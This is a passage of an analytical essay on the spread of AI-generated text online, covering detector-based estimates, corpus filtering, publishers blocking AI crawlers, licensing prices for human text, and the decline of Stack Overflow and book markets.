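If synthetic text held steady at 50% of new pages, its overall share would keep rising as new pages replaced older human ones, but more and more slowly. If a fifth of all pages turned over each year, the synthetic share would gain 8 points in a year starting from 10%, but only about 5 points starting from 24%. The acceleration must therefore come from somewhere else, and Graphite's sample of dated articles leaves out much of the web. Nearly four-fifths of the increase that Visokay and colleagues measured came from the sites with the fewest important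 links pointing to them. These are small businesses, local organisations and personal sites, such as a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville. The synthetic share may have levelled off among articles while still rising on these smaller sites.

### After filtering

Corpus builders discard most of a crawl, so the synthetic share of a training corpus is not the same as that of the web. Published estimates for filtered corpora are rare. Min, Qiao and colleagues (2026) give one in a single sentence of an appendix to *GEM*, a paper about sorting web pages into topics so that builders can mix them in better proportions. They cleaned raw Common Crawl pages with a standard set of filters, screened the result with a detector called Binoculars, and estimated that less than 0.5% of it was likely to be AI-generated.

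Min and colleagues don't say which years their pages come from, and a crawl from before 2023 would give the same result with no filtering at all. They also don't report the share of synthetic text before filtering, so we can't tell from this result whether ordinary filters remove nearly all of it.

Binoculars also misses a lot of synthetic text. In tests by Visokay and colleagues, it caught 73% of fully synthetic English text on one benchmark, but only 34% of texts written jointly by people and models. Open Pangram caught 94% of those joint texts. Dolezal and colleagues found that Binoculars' detection rate fell from 100% to 88.6% when they wrapped the same synthetic text in a web page's code. But these misses are not enough to explain the low figure. Even if Binoculars had caught only 34% of synthetic text, a flagged share of 0.5% would mean a true share of about 1.5%. Old pages or effective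 filters must account for the rest, and the paper gives no way to tell which.

Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, propose scoring a corpus as a whole. They measure how varied its vocabulary is, how steeply its rare word sequences fall away, and how much three small language models disagree about the predictability of each document. In synthetic text, they expect less variety, a steeper fall and less disagreement. The score is the distance between these three measurements, f, and their averages in text known to be older than chatbots, μ:

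score = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)).

Σ describes how much the three measurements normally vary in clean text, separately and together. With one measurement, the score is the number of standard deviations from the clean-text average. If clean text averages 0.60 for vocabulary with a standard deviation of 0.02, a corpus at 0.54 gets a score of 3. With several measurements, Σ also prevents double-counting of the same evidence when two of them tend to move together.

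Myakala and colleagues acknowledge that their results so far are modest. They built 36 corpora of 20 documents each from handwritten sentences and repetitive templates. The combined score ranked the corpora by synthetic share with a correlation of 0.930, but vocabulary alone did better, at 0.969. A vocabulary test easily detects repetitive templates, so this result may not carry over to fluent text.

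A simple method for setting the alarm threshold was meant to flag 5% of clean text but flagged 21% of the legal, clinical and encyclopedic samples. Setting the threshold using a separate set of clean documents reduced the rate to between 4% and 7% in every field.

They also trained a small model on a corpus that was 70% synthetic, hoping to show that removing the highest-scoring pieces would help it learn facts. The model learned nearly all the facts without pruning, and it got worse only when pruning began to remove clean documents.

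The speed of the three small models is also a practical obstacle. On one processor core, without optimization, they would take 155 to 294 days to score a billion tokens, and training corpora now contain trillions. Myakala and colleagues haven't applied the score to any real training corpus, so there is no second figure to compare with the one from *GEM*.

### Comparing the figures

| Study | What it counts | Period | Share |
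|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | English pages | July 2026 | 10% |
| Pew | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly archived English pages | Mid-2025 | 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles, if mostly AI | Early 2026 | 50% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in any language with enough text | August 2026 | 24% |
| He and Govindan | Whole sites, if mostly AI | January–July 2026 | 20.9% |
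| Min and colleagues | Documents in a filtered corpus | Not given | Under 0.5% |

Hardly any two rows count the same thing. A florist's site with forty synthetic product pages and one human blog post would add forty pages to one tally, one site to another and nothing to Graphite's. The studies also treat mixed text differently. Pew counts a page at a score of 0.2, while Graphite generally requires most of the article to be AI-written or AI-assisted.

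Differences between detectors also contribute to the differences between the studies' results. Where the studies agree, they are less independent than they look, because Pew, Dolezal, Graphite and Visokay all relied at least partly on Pangram's detectors. In Visokay's tests, Pangram's open and commercial versions tended to miss the same texts, so a kind of synthetic text that one version misses may be missing from several rows of the table.

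### Shares and amounts

All of these studies measure shares, so none of them shows whether the amount of human text has fallen. If 24% of pages are now synthetic or mixed, the number of purely human pages is unchanged if the total has grown by about 32% since before ChatGPT, and has fallen by 24% if the total hasn't grown.

The size of the archive can't settle the matter, because it reflects how much the crawler collected, and the web is much larger. The number of usable pages in a Common Crawl snapshot has varied between 1.11 and 2.06 billion since 2019. When a crawler collects a fixed number of pages, dilution on the web can also reduce the amount of human text in the corpus. If every snapshot holds 2 billion pages, a rise in the synthetic share from zero to 24% removes 480 million human pages from the snapshot, though they may all still be online.

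The count of human pages can also fall while their authors stay on the web. When a rabbit breeder asks a chatbot to tidy up a page from 2019, a human page becomes a mixed one, with the same author and perhaps the same facts. Some paywalled sites also block Common Crawl, as Axios points out, so their writing, most of it presumably human, never enters the sample.

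## Human text withheld from crawlers and sold under licence

Some human text never reaches Common Crawl because its owners disallow the crawler. They may be hoarding text as people once hoarded good silver, in line with Gresham's law. If so, we would expect owners of good text to disallow the crawler more often than owners of bad text, and to do so partly because bad text is spreading. We would also expect them to grant access to a buyer who offers better terms.

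### Which sites bar AI crawlers

Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2026), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 sites known for misinformation. They took the ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, an organisation that assesses news outlets, and searched each site's robots.txt file for rules against 63 AI-related crawlers. Among sites that had the file, 60.0% of the reputable ones and 9.1% of the misinformation ones barred at least one AI crawler from the whole site. Misinformation sites were less likely to have the file, so as shares of all working sites the figures are about 58% and 7%.

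Large sites have technical staff and lawyers, so some of this gap could come from size. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, checked the million most visited sites in September 2025. More popular sites were indeed more likely to bar GPTBot, the crawler with which OpenAI collects training data, but the subject and accuracy of a site also made a large difference:

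| Group of sites | Share that barred GPTBot |
|---|---|
| Top 1,000 | 25.2% |
| Top 100,000 | 13.4% |
| Top million | 10.6% |
| Education | 9.0% |
| Shopping | 4.0% |
| News outlets, high factual accuracy | 55.4% |
| News outlets, mixed accuracy | 8.4% |
| News outlets, low accuracy | 3.7% |

The accuracy ratings in the last three rows also come from Media Bias/Fact Check, so the two studies would share any errors in them.

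Popularity probably explains part of why reputable sites bar AI crawlers more often than misinformation sites do. Fifteen of the misinformation sites were among the world's 10,000 most visited, and Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues could reach 14 of them. Four of the 14, or 29%, barred an AI crawler, which is three times the rate for misinformation sites overall but half the rate for reputable ones. With so few sites, this is a rough check.

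What a site sells seems to matter too. Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*, read the robots.txt files of 569 software and finance startups on 7 October 2026. Only 3.2% barred a crawler that collects training data, and 0.5% barred one that serves AI search. Mehri and colleagues sell measurements of how visible companies are in AI answers, so they have a commercial interest in the subject, but they fixed their counting rules before collecting the main data.

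Startups publish mostly marketing and documentation, which they want as many people as possible to find. A shop also gains if a chatbot uses its page about kettles. But a newspaper sells the text itself. Owners who bar crawlers therefore tend to have another market for their writing, just as good money must have another market for Gresham's law to apply.

Reputable and misinformation sites differ less clearly in server-level blocking, where a server refuses a crawler's requests regardless of the site's robots.txt file. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues tested for such blocking by requesting each home page under the names of two Anthropic crawlers. For ClaudeBot, 24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites refused the request. For Anthropic-AI, an older name, the figures were 18.0% and 10.2%.

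Of the 486 reputable sites that refused both crawlers, 230 had also barred both in robots.txt, but only one of the 56 misinformation sites that refused both had done so. Many misinformation sites were therefore harder to crawl than their robots.txt files indicated, perhaps because hosting companies or security software refuse these crawlers without the owner having thought about it.

Misinformation also differs from synthetic text, since a person can write misinformation and a reputable paper can publish a weather report written by a chatbot. These studies show that accurate news sites ask crawlers to stay out more often than inaccurate ones, but not that human text is withheld from crawlers more often than synthetic text. Testing that would require running a detector on a large sample of sites and comparing the robots.txt files of the mostly human and mostly synthetic ones.

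### Why owners started blocking

The share of reputable news sites that barred at least one AI crawler rose from 23% in September 2023 to 50% in January 2024, and then more slowly to nearly 60% by May 2025. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues took these figures from old copies in the Internet Archive, which also let them follow individual crawlers:

| Crawler | September 2023 | January 2024 | May 2024 | May 2025 |
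|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot (OpenAI) | 16.3% | 45.1% | 52.8% | 52.5% |
| CCBot (Common Crawl) | 4.8% | 32.8% | 40.6% | 48.3% |
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic) | 0.1% or less | 1.2% or less | 6.5% | 42.2% |

OpenAI announced GPTBot in August 2023 and said it would obey robots.txt. Most of the blocking of GPTBot came in the next five months. Site owners could have barred Common Crawl's crawler long before, but few did. In a sample of sites that Americans shared on Twitter, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that only about 3% barred it in September 2022.

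The timing counts against the idea that site owners were reacting to synthetic text. Dolezal and colleagues estimate that the share of new websites that were synthetic or mixed kept rising until mid-2025. The share of reputable sites barring GPTBot stayed flat for the last year of that period. The most worried owners may have acted early, but owners' rules still seem to have followed news about crawlers much more closely than the amount of synthetic text. In June 2024, the press reported that the crawler run by the AI search company Perplexity was ignoring robots.txt. The next month, 26 reputable sites that had given the crawler partial access barred it completely.

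A simpler explanation is that AI companies did not pay. Search engines also copy pages without paying, but they send readers back. *Your site, your rules*, a post by Lee and Becker for the internet company Cloudflare, describes this as a 30-year bargain that AI companies broke by taking text and returning nothing. Cloudflare sells tools for controlling crawlers, so it has a commercial interest in this account, but the traffic figures support it. According to Digiday's *In Graphic Detail*, the bot-tracking company TollBit found that AI tools supplied about 0.12% of the visitors publishers received through links from other sites, while Google supplied roughly 80%.

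Crawler blocks resemble hoarding in one respect, because owners hold back something that a buyer undervalues, but they are weak evidence that bad text is the cause of the withholding.

### What the blocks keep out of a corpus

A robots.txt file is a request that a crawler can ignore. TollBit found that 30% of visits by AI bots in the last quarter of 2025 went to pages that robots.txt disallowed. For ChatGPT-User, which fetches a page when someone asks ChatGPT a question, the figure was 42%. TollBit helps publishers charge bots for access, so it benefits if publishers see the problem as serious.

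These figures are weak evidence about training corpora because they combine training crawlers with bots that fetch pages to answer a question. Visits by training crawlers fell by about 15% between the second and fourth quarters of 2025, while visits by the other bots rose by about a third. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite two studies from 2024 and 2025 in which the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed robots.txt. They also point out that if a site bars GPTBot but not ChatGPT-User, its text can appear in a user's conversation, and a company that trains on conversations may still train on that text.

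Owners may object to training without saying so in robots.txt. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre and colleagues, 2024) audited the sites behind several widely used corpora, including C4, which Google researchers made from Common Crawl. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti report that robots.txt restricted about 5% of C4, and that the share rose to 45% once the audit included the sites' terms of service. Crawlers can't easily read terms of service, so much of that text stays open in practice even though its owners have refused permission.

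Old copies of now-restricted pages also survive in training datasets. FineWeb-Edu is a collection of web pages that a classifier judged to be educational. More than 20% of its text from before 2024 came from sites that now bar Common Crawl from those same pages.

Blocking crawlers probably has a small effect on the overall mix of text. About 9.5% of the top million sites bar Common Crawl's crawler. Visokay and colleagues estimated that 24% of the pages in the August 2026 snapshot, which already lacked the barred pages, were synthetic or mixed. If all the missing pages are human and make up 9.5% of all human pages, then 8 are missing for every 76 human pages in the snapshot. Restoring them would lower the synthetic share from 24% to 24 out of 108, or about 22%, so under these assumptions robots.txt accounts for about two percentage points. The figure would be higher if the sites that block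 have unusually many pages, as old newspapers might.

The effect could be much larger among news sites. In May 2025, 48.3% of reputable sites and 3.1% of misinformation sites barred Common Crawl. Suppose a crawl would find 100 reputable pages and 100 misinformation pages if every site were open. If pages disappear at the same rates, about 52 reputable and 97 misinformation pages remain, so the reputable share falls from half to 35%.

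Published corpora show some movement in this direction. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared the 2020 and 2025 releases of FineWeb, a filtered English corpus made from Common Crawl, and found that the share of text from outlets with high factual ratings fell from 0.46% to 0.26%. They don't claim that blocking caused this, and the web changed in many other ways in that time. Such outlets supplied less than half a percent of the corpus even in 2020, so a builder could lose most of their text without noticing a change in how large the corpus is.

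The share of FineWeb text that scored high enough on educational quality for FineWeb-Edu averaged 8.3% before 2022 and 9.7% afterwards. This is some evidence against a general decline in quality, but the classifier was trained on a language model's scores. Neat, explanatory chatbot prose might score well, so the rise is compatible with more synthetic text.

### One source in six

AI search tools depend on the open web more directly, since they look up pages and cite them. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment, then ran Pangram's detector on the pages cited in the answers. The detector classified about 16% of the distinct sources as AI-generated. The share was highest for questions about the environment.

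Allaham and Diakopoulos suggest that blocking by reputable news sites may affect what these tools cite. They did not test this, and doing so would be hard without knowing which pages a tool would have cited if every site were open. The 16% is also within the range of estimates for the whole web, so the tools may cite synthetic pages simply because there are many of them. The figure measures what readers see in AI answers and can't be used to estimate the synthetic share of a training corpus.

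### What blocking costs a publisher

Publishers that block AI crawlers may lose readers, whereas people who hoarded silver gave up little except the use of the money. In *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, Zhao and Berman (2026) studied 30 large news sites, including CNN, the BBC and the New York Times. About three-quarters of them began blocking AI crawlers from mid-2023 onwards.

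Because the sites blocked crawlers at different times, Zhao and Berman could compare the change in visits to each blocking site with the change over the same weeks at sites that had not yet blocked or never did. They estimated that blocking reduced visits by about 7% within six weeks. They got similar results from three sources of traffic data, and visits had shown no unusual trend before the blocks.

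The estimate is imprecise. Data from the analytics company SimilarWeb give a plausible range from a fall of about 1% to a fall of about 13%. A panel of American households, which counts only human visitors, gives a range from a 14% fall to a 2% rise, so some of the lost "visitors" may have been bots. In the SimilarWeb data, the effect is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero after about 20 weeks. Zhao and Berman also found no fall among publishers ranked from 101st to 500th.

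It is also unclear how blocking would reduce readership so quickly. Zhao and Berman suggest that chatbots mention a blocked publisher less often, so fewer people think of visiting it. But a rule against GPTBot can't remove articles from a model that OpenAI has already trained, and a new model takes much longer than six weeks to reach the public. The explanation is more plausible for rules against bots that fetch pages live, but few people reached news sites through chatbots before May 2024, when the main analysis ends.

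Some publishers removed their blocks in 2024. Most kept them, possibly because they expected a later benefit to outweigh the loss. Zhao and Berman mention one such benefit, a stronger position in licence negotiations.

They also found that, after ChatGPT's release, the number of advertised jobs for writers and editors at these publishers held up better than the number for other roles. Because this comparison doesn't separate publishers that blocked crawlers from those that didn't, it offers no evidence that withholding text protects the people who write it.

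### Cloudflare changes the default

Until recently, a rule against AI crawlers usually meant that someone at the site had chosen to write it. Cloudflare has made this less certain. More than 20% of web domains use its network, which sits between a site and its visitors and can block a crawler before it reaches a page. Cloudflare (2025) reported that by September 2025 more than 3.8 million domains used its managed robots.txt service to signal that their content should not be used for training.

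In July 2026 Lee and Becker announced that from 15 September Cloudflare's default for new domains would be to block training crawlers, and bots that act for individual users, from any page that displayed advertisements. Engadget's *Cloudflare will filter out web crawlers that serve AI companies* reported that free accounts would also switch to this default unless their owners opted out.

The plan was difficult to apply to Google, Apple and Microsoft, each of which uses a single crawler for both search and training. Lee and Becker said that customers who blocked training would block these crawlers too. A newspaper would have had to choose between letting Google train on its articles and disappearing from Google's search results.

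Cloudflare backed away from this in two steps. In August it introduced a tool that writes a site's preferences into robots.txt. Rijo (2026), in *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training*, reported that domains funded by advertising would disallow AI training by default. On 15 September, Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) announced a setting that lets a site refuse training and remain in search.

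*Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Cloudflare still blocks crawlers that only collect training data, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon. It allows crawlers from Google, Apple and Microsoft but publishes a new rule asking them not to train on what they find. Site owners depend on those companies to comply, and Microsoft plans to start reading the rule only in early 2027. A stricter setting blocks all three companies' crawlers completely, including for search.

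By late September, 17% of Cloudflare's sites blocked AI training and fewer than 1% blocked search. Site owners are evidently much more willing to withhold text from AI training, which gives them nothing in return, than from search, which sends them visitors.

The new defaults make blocking a worse measure of hoarding, because an owner who never opened the settings page may now count as withholding text. Cloudflare also chose which pages to protect by whether they carried advertisements. Lee and Becker reason that an advertisement shows the owner wanted a person to see the page. But a chatbot-written list of the best kettles with advertisements gets the same protection as a reporter's article, so the default may keep a good deal of synthetic text out of training corpora along with the human text.

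### What buyers pay

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the *Wall Street Journal*, the *Washington Post*, *Le Monde* and several other newspapers allowed OpenAI's crawlers while barring those of its competitors, which they attribute to licensing agreements. This is the best evidence that withheld text can become available again, although only to one company and not to Common Crawl.

Most such contracts are confidential, and press reports usually give only totals. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2024 that OpenAI's agreement with News Corp, the paper's owner, could be worth more than $250 million over five years. Reuters had reported that February that Google would pay the discussion site Reddit about $60 million a year. Neither sum can be converted into a price per word, because the companies have not said how much text the payments cover. OpenAI's payments also cover the right to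 show News Corp's journalism in ChatGPT's answers. Reddit sells posts that its users wrote without pay, so Google's payment gives those users no direct reason to keep contributing.

A licence doesn't bring back the visitors that publishers used to get in return for letting crawlers read their sites, either. TollBit found that the click-through rate from AI tools to sites with AI licensing deals fell from 8.8% in the first quarter of 2025 to 1.33% in the last.

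Books are easier to price because each is a separate item. In late 2024 the publisher HarperCollins offered some of its authors a deal in which an AI company would pay $5,000 per title for three years, with half going to the author.

The best-known figure for books, about $3,000 each, comes from a lawsuit. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay at least $1.5 billion to settle with authors whose work it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The payment compensates them for past copying and gives Anthropic no licence for future training. American law allows damages of $750 to $150,000 per work when infringement is wilful, so the amount reflects what a jury might have awarded more than the value of a book as training data.

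The same case revealed a cheaper source of text, printed books. According to Judge William Alsup's ruling of June 2025, Anthropic spent many millions of dollars on printed books, often second-hand, then cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. He held that scanning the books and training on them were both fair use, so neither needed a licence. Other courts may disagree, but under this ruling an AI company could train on a book for little more than the cost of buying and scanning a copy.

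Cloudflare introduced a marketplace in 2025 in which sites could charge crawlers for access. Engadget reports that the marketplace's replacement, Pay Per Use, instead pays a site when its content appears in a chatbot's answer. Under those terms, an article that improves a model but never appears in an answer earns nothing, so the scheme does not put a price on training data.

### A price per token

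Prices per token make these sources easier to compare. A 100,000-word book has roughly 130,000 tokens. The table uses the HarperCollins offer and assumed prices of $10 for a second-hand copy and $10 per million tokens of language model output. It leaves out the cost of scanning.

| Source | Price | Tokens | Cents per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed book | $5,000 | 130,000 | 3.8 |
| Second-hand copy | $10 | 130,000 | 0.0077 |
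| Model output | $10 | 1,000,000 | 0.001 |

A licensed token costs about 3,800 times as much as a synthetic one. Most of that premium must pay for something other than the words, such as permission, a clean digital file or protection from a lawsuit, because a second-hand copy of the licensed book contains the same words for $4,990 less. On these figures, a buyer needs to pay at most about eight times the synthetic price for the human words themselves.

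That ratio depends heavily on the assumed price of model output. At $1 per million tokens it would be 77, and at $50 it would be 1.5. A company that runs its own model would probably pay less than a customer does, but it would have to discard some of the output. Scanning costs would raise the ratio. If scanning added $10 per book, human text would cost about 15 times as much as synthetic text at the original price of model output.

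In the experiment with children's stories, roughly four synthetic tokens were worth one original token. At $10 per million, four synthetic tokens cost 0.004 cents, about half the price of one token from a second-hand book. A builder who trusted that ratio would buy synthetic text, but a ratio from such small models would be a poor guide to the value of a biography or a chemistry textbook.

### Does a premium fit Gresham's law?

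Rolnick and Weber argued that good money need not disappear if people can spend it at a premium. Licensing provides such a premium for human text. Whether this counts against the comparison with Gresham's law depends on where the premium is available.

When a newspaper closes its pages to crawlers and sells them to OpenAI, people who rely on the free crawl, such as university researchers, lose access to its text, much as the United States lost gold to other countries before 1834. For them, the premium on licensed text fits Gresham's law well.

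OpenAI now pays for the newspaper's text, which remains in use at a price that reflects some of its value, as Rolnick and Weber would expect. A company with enough money can therefore avoid much of the problem by buying licences, while researchers and smaller developers train on whatever remains open.

The premium may have little to do with human authorship, which weakens both versions. A publisher can charge for a licence because it owns the copyright and can bar a crawler or sue. It could do the same with an article that a chatbot drafted and an editor revised. Better evidence would be a contract that sets a higher rate for articles people wrote than for articles a model wrote, with the same rights attached to both.

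## Human text that is no longer written

A newspaper that bars crawlers still has its articles and may sell them later, but when a programmer stops answering strangers' questions, those answers are never written and there is nothing to sell. People may stop writing because of substitution or displacement, and only displacement is closely related to Gresham's law.

Substitution happens when readers get what they need from a model instead of visiting a page. If people ask a chatbot how to descale a kettle, the page that explains it loses visitors, and its author eventually stops writing such pages. This is like paying by card, which takes coins out of use without putting worse coins in their place. Displacement happens when readers still look for a text, but synthetic texts compete with human ones on the same terms and take so much of the audience that human writers give up. Both leave less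 human text for future models, but a reliable label for human text would help only against displacement.

### The fall of Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, is the usual example of exit. It has lost nearly all of its new questions:

| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 | 207,000 |
| Early 2023 | 100,000 |
| January 2025 | Over 21,000 |
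| December 2025 | 3,607 |
| July 2026 | 1,304 |

The first and last figures come from Stack Overflow's public data tool, as reported in Huxiu's *Stack Overflow月度新提问量降至1304个，AI工具与社区文化导致衰退* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site. The others come from Futurism's *Stack Underflow*. The share of developers who use AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 79% in 2025, according to surveys summarised in Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026).

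The site was shrinking long before ChatGPT. Huxiu partly blames strict moderation, under which nearly half of new users' questions were closed or marked down. But the earlier decline was much slower, averaging about 8% a year between 2014 and early 2023. If it had continued at that rate, the site would still have received about 75,000 questions in July 2026. At twice that rate, it would have received about 55,000.

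In the preprint *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023), Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs tried to isolate ChatGPT's effect on Stack Overflow by comparing its weekly posts with those on four other platforms. Two were its Russian- and Chinese-language counterparts, whose users had trouble getting access to ChatGPT. The other two were mathematics sites, where ChatGPT performed poorly. They estimated that Stack Overflow had 15.6% fewer weekly posts than it would have had if its activity had changed at the same rate as activity on the other platforms.

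The version published in 2024 put the fall at 25%. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, object that this comparison still includes the effects of anything that affected only Stack Overflow. The criticism is fair for the exact percentage, but problems specific to Stack Overflow can hardly explain a fall from 100,000 questions a month to 1,304.

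Most of the evidence from Stack Overflow points to substitution. Posts about Python and JavaScript, two of the most widely used programming languages, fell more than average, according to INET Oxford's *New study reveals impact of ChatGPT on public knowledge sharing*. Knowledge at Wharton reports that Neha Sharma and Simin Li found a 13.4% drop in posts on existing topics, the kind most likely to be in a model's training data. Seven months after ChatGPT's release, novel questions made up 40.9% of posts, the highest share between 2020 and 2023. That share could have risen even if people asked no more novel questions than before, because a 13.4% fall in posts on existing topics would be enough to lift it from about 37.5% to 40.9%.

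### Do the experts leave?

Stack Overflow's ban on AI-written answers limits the displacement of human text but doesn't eliminate it. *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange* (2026) looked for words typical of language models across Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Among 9,573 people who had answered regularly both before and after ChatGPT's release, use of these words rose more on sites with more code. The result was statistically significant on only one measure, and people can pick up a chatbot's vocabulary without using it to write. Still, some regular contributors may have kept answering but started using AI for part of their writing.

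Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland argues that synthetic answers are driving experts away. Ching's working paper, *When Effort Stops Signalling*, follows 24,304 contributors over 17 months and is covered in InfrastructureNews' *Non-expert contributions look increasingly similar* (2026). According to some accounts, including 爱范儿's *AI正在吃光互联网，可我们快没东西喂它了* (2026), the most skilled users were more likely than others to leave.

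The university's press release, reprinted in The Daily Blog's *AI drives experts from online community*, makes the weaker claim that less established users tended to leave first, but departures among high-reputation users sped up and gradually closed the gap. Suppose 6% of newcomers leave every month, while the monthly rate for experts rises from 2% to 5%. Experts are then leaving faster than before, but an expert is still less likely to leave than a newcomer.

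Ching attributes these departures to "signal compression", meaning that a chatbot's answer now looks so much like an expert's that expertise no longer earns recognition. That would be displacement, similar to Cao's exit spiral but with reputation in place of money. However, experts may also leave because there are fewer questions to answer, an indirect effect of substitution, and a record of departures would look the same in either case. The timing is also awkward, because the departures sped up in 2022, according to the release, and ChatGPT came out only on 30 November of that year.

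*Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (Kim, Vitale and colleagues, 2026) provides a better test, because it also records which answers people accepted. It sorts Stack Overflow's more active users into "consumers", who had mostly asked questions in the year before ChatGPT's release, and "producers", who had mostly answered them. After the release, consumers wrote more answers, and these became more similar to the answers GPT-3.5 gave to the same questions. Askers accepted a smaller share of them. Producers wrote fewer answers, but askers accepted a larger share.

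This doesn't fit displacement well. If programmers had been treating synthetic answers as equal to expert ones, the experts' acceptance rate shouldn't have risen. Programmers can run the code they are given, an easy test that readers of most other writing lack.

Some of the change in roles may be an artefact of how the study sorted people. A programmer who asked nine questions and gave one answer that year counts as a consumer, but may just have had more problems than usual. The sorting period ended just as ChatGPT came out, so any return to normal habits would coincide with ChatGPT's effect. Kim and colleagues got similar results with different thresholds, but this doesn't remove the problem.

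### Reddit did not empty

People on Reddit kept asking for help. Ibrahim and Zaki compared 26 communities that give factual advice, on subjects such as law, money and computer trouble, with 90 hobby communities, such as those for knitting and houseplants. From December 2022 to May 2023, posts in the advice communities were up 5.1% on the same months a year earlier, relative to the hobby ones. The margin of error ran from a 3.4% fall to a rise of about 14%.

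They then repeated the comparison at 66 earlier dates, when ChatGPT can't have had any effect. Communities devoted to idle curiosity, such as r/explainlikeimfive, had been losing about 18% of their posts a year for at least five years before ChatGPT's release, and their posts fell by 18% after it. A study that looked only at the later fall could easily mistake it for substitution.

For the advice communities, the comparisons at 66 earlier dates gave results ranging from a fall of about 12% to a rise of about 10%, so the method is noisy. The main finding still holds up well, because an upward drift could have hidden a true fall of more than about 4% only if it was stronger in early 2023 than at any of those earlier dates.

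The total could also have stayed steady because AI-written posts replaced human ones. Ibrahim and Zaki ran a detector on 274,411 posts and estimated that by 2024–25 the AI share had risen 2 to 3 percentage points more in the advice communities than in the hobby ones. They calculated that this difference would have to be about 5.1 points to make it plausible again that human posts had fallen by 8.3%, the smallest decline earlier work had reported on Reddit. They found no comparable rise in comments, but this is weaker evidence because their detectors struggled to distinguish several models' comments from human ones.

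The main comparison ends six months after ChatGPT's release, so it could have missed a slower decline. By 2024–25, posts in the advice communities were up 24% relative to those in the hobby communities. Google had by then licensed Reddit's content and added AI answers to search, so the rise doesn't isolate the effect of chatbots, but it is hard to reconcile with a large share of users having left the advice communities.

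Stack Overflow may therefore be a poor guide to the rest of the web. Even a similar site can shrink for reasons specific to it. *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026) describes a collapse in questions about the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, but can't separate the effect of AI assistants from that of swings in the cryptocurrency market.

### Novels on the same shelf

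The market for self-published novels is a much better place to look for displacement, because readers find human and synthetic books in the same shop. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* uses a random sample of genre fiction released on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026, and daily sales data from a large publisher. The researchers divided each book into chapters, ran them through Pangram's detector and calculated the share of passages it flagged. None of the books included a statement on whether they contained AI text.

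| Passages flagged | Share of books | Share of sales | Share of revenue | Share of top 5% of sellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% | 73% |
| Up to 25% | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% | 17% |
| More than 25% | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 10% |

On these figures, a book with substantial AI text earned about half as much as one with none. Readers seem to tell the books apart to some degree, or at least to prefer what human authors offer. But synthetic books' share of sales rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% by mid-2026.

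In the sample, sales of books with no AI text were more than four times as high in early 2026 as in early 2023. Overall sales were 7.3 times those of early 2023, and books with no AI text still made up roughly 60% of the total. These multiples are misleading, though, because the sample contains no books from before 2023. Even if authors had released the same number of books every quarter, the catalogue would have grown 13-fold in 13 quarters.

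A fairer measure is what each book earned from advance orders and its first three months on sale. In seven of eight genres, books with no AI text released in 2025 earned less by this measure than those released in 2023. The exception was fantasy, supernatural and horror, where earnings rose by 35%. AI text had appeared latest in that genre and was least common there. The pattern fits displacement, though with only eight genres, other explanations are easy to find.

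The averages also cover different authors in different years. In early 2023 nearly every author was in the group with no AI text, but by 2025 many had begun using AI. If those who switched had been selling better than the rest, the average for the remaining authors would have fallen even if none of them had lost a reader. Revenue per book rose in 2024 before falling, even though AI text was already spreading.

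Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription service, comes closer to the conditions for Gresham's law, because subscribers pay the same fee whichever books they borrow. In genres where more books were available through the service, the sales lead of human books over substantially synthetic ones was 8.5 percentage points smaller. This compares genres, so it doesn't establish that the subscription caused the difference.

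The study didn't test whether authors wrote fewer human books, and the counts from Reimers and Waldfogel suggest that human titles increased. Lower earnings may cause authors to stop publishing later. Some may also keep publishing but stop writing the text themselves. For example, a novelist who used to write two books a year might now have a model draft ten. Among 385 authors who released further books with substantial AI text after their first, 287 increased their monthly output.

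### When the answer comes before the page

Search engines have begun to answer questions themselves, so fewer people click through to web pages. Agarwal and Sen tested this with a browser extension that more than 1,000 people installed in early 2026. The extension removed Google's AI Overviews, the summaries shown with search results, for a randomly chosen group of users. Over the two-week study, when an overview appeared, it reduced clicks on ordinary links by 39.8% and increased searches with no clicks by 34.5%. Users who saw overviews did not rate their searches as better, and those who clicked through spent no longer on the pages they reached.

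The 39.8% drop in clicks applies only to searches that produce an overview. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*, overviews appear on about a fifth of results pages. If those searches would otherwise have led to as many clicks as the average search, websites lose about 8% of all clicks from search. For searches phrased as questions, 58% of which produce an overview, the loss would be about 23%.

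This is mostly substitution. An AI overview competes with human pages for the same readers, but on different terms, because Google chooses where to put it. Agarwal and Sen found that most of the loss of clicks came from overviews at the top of the page. Labelling the links to human writing further down would make little difference to readers who never scroll to them.

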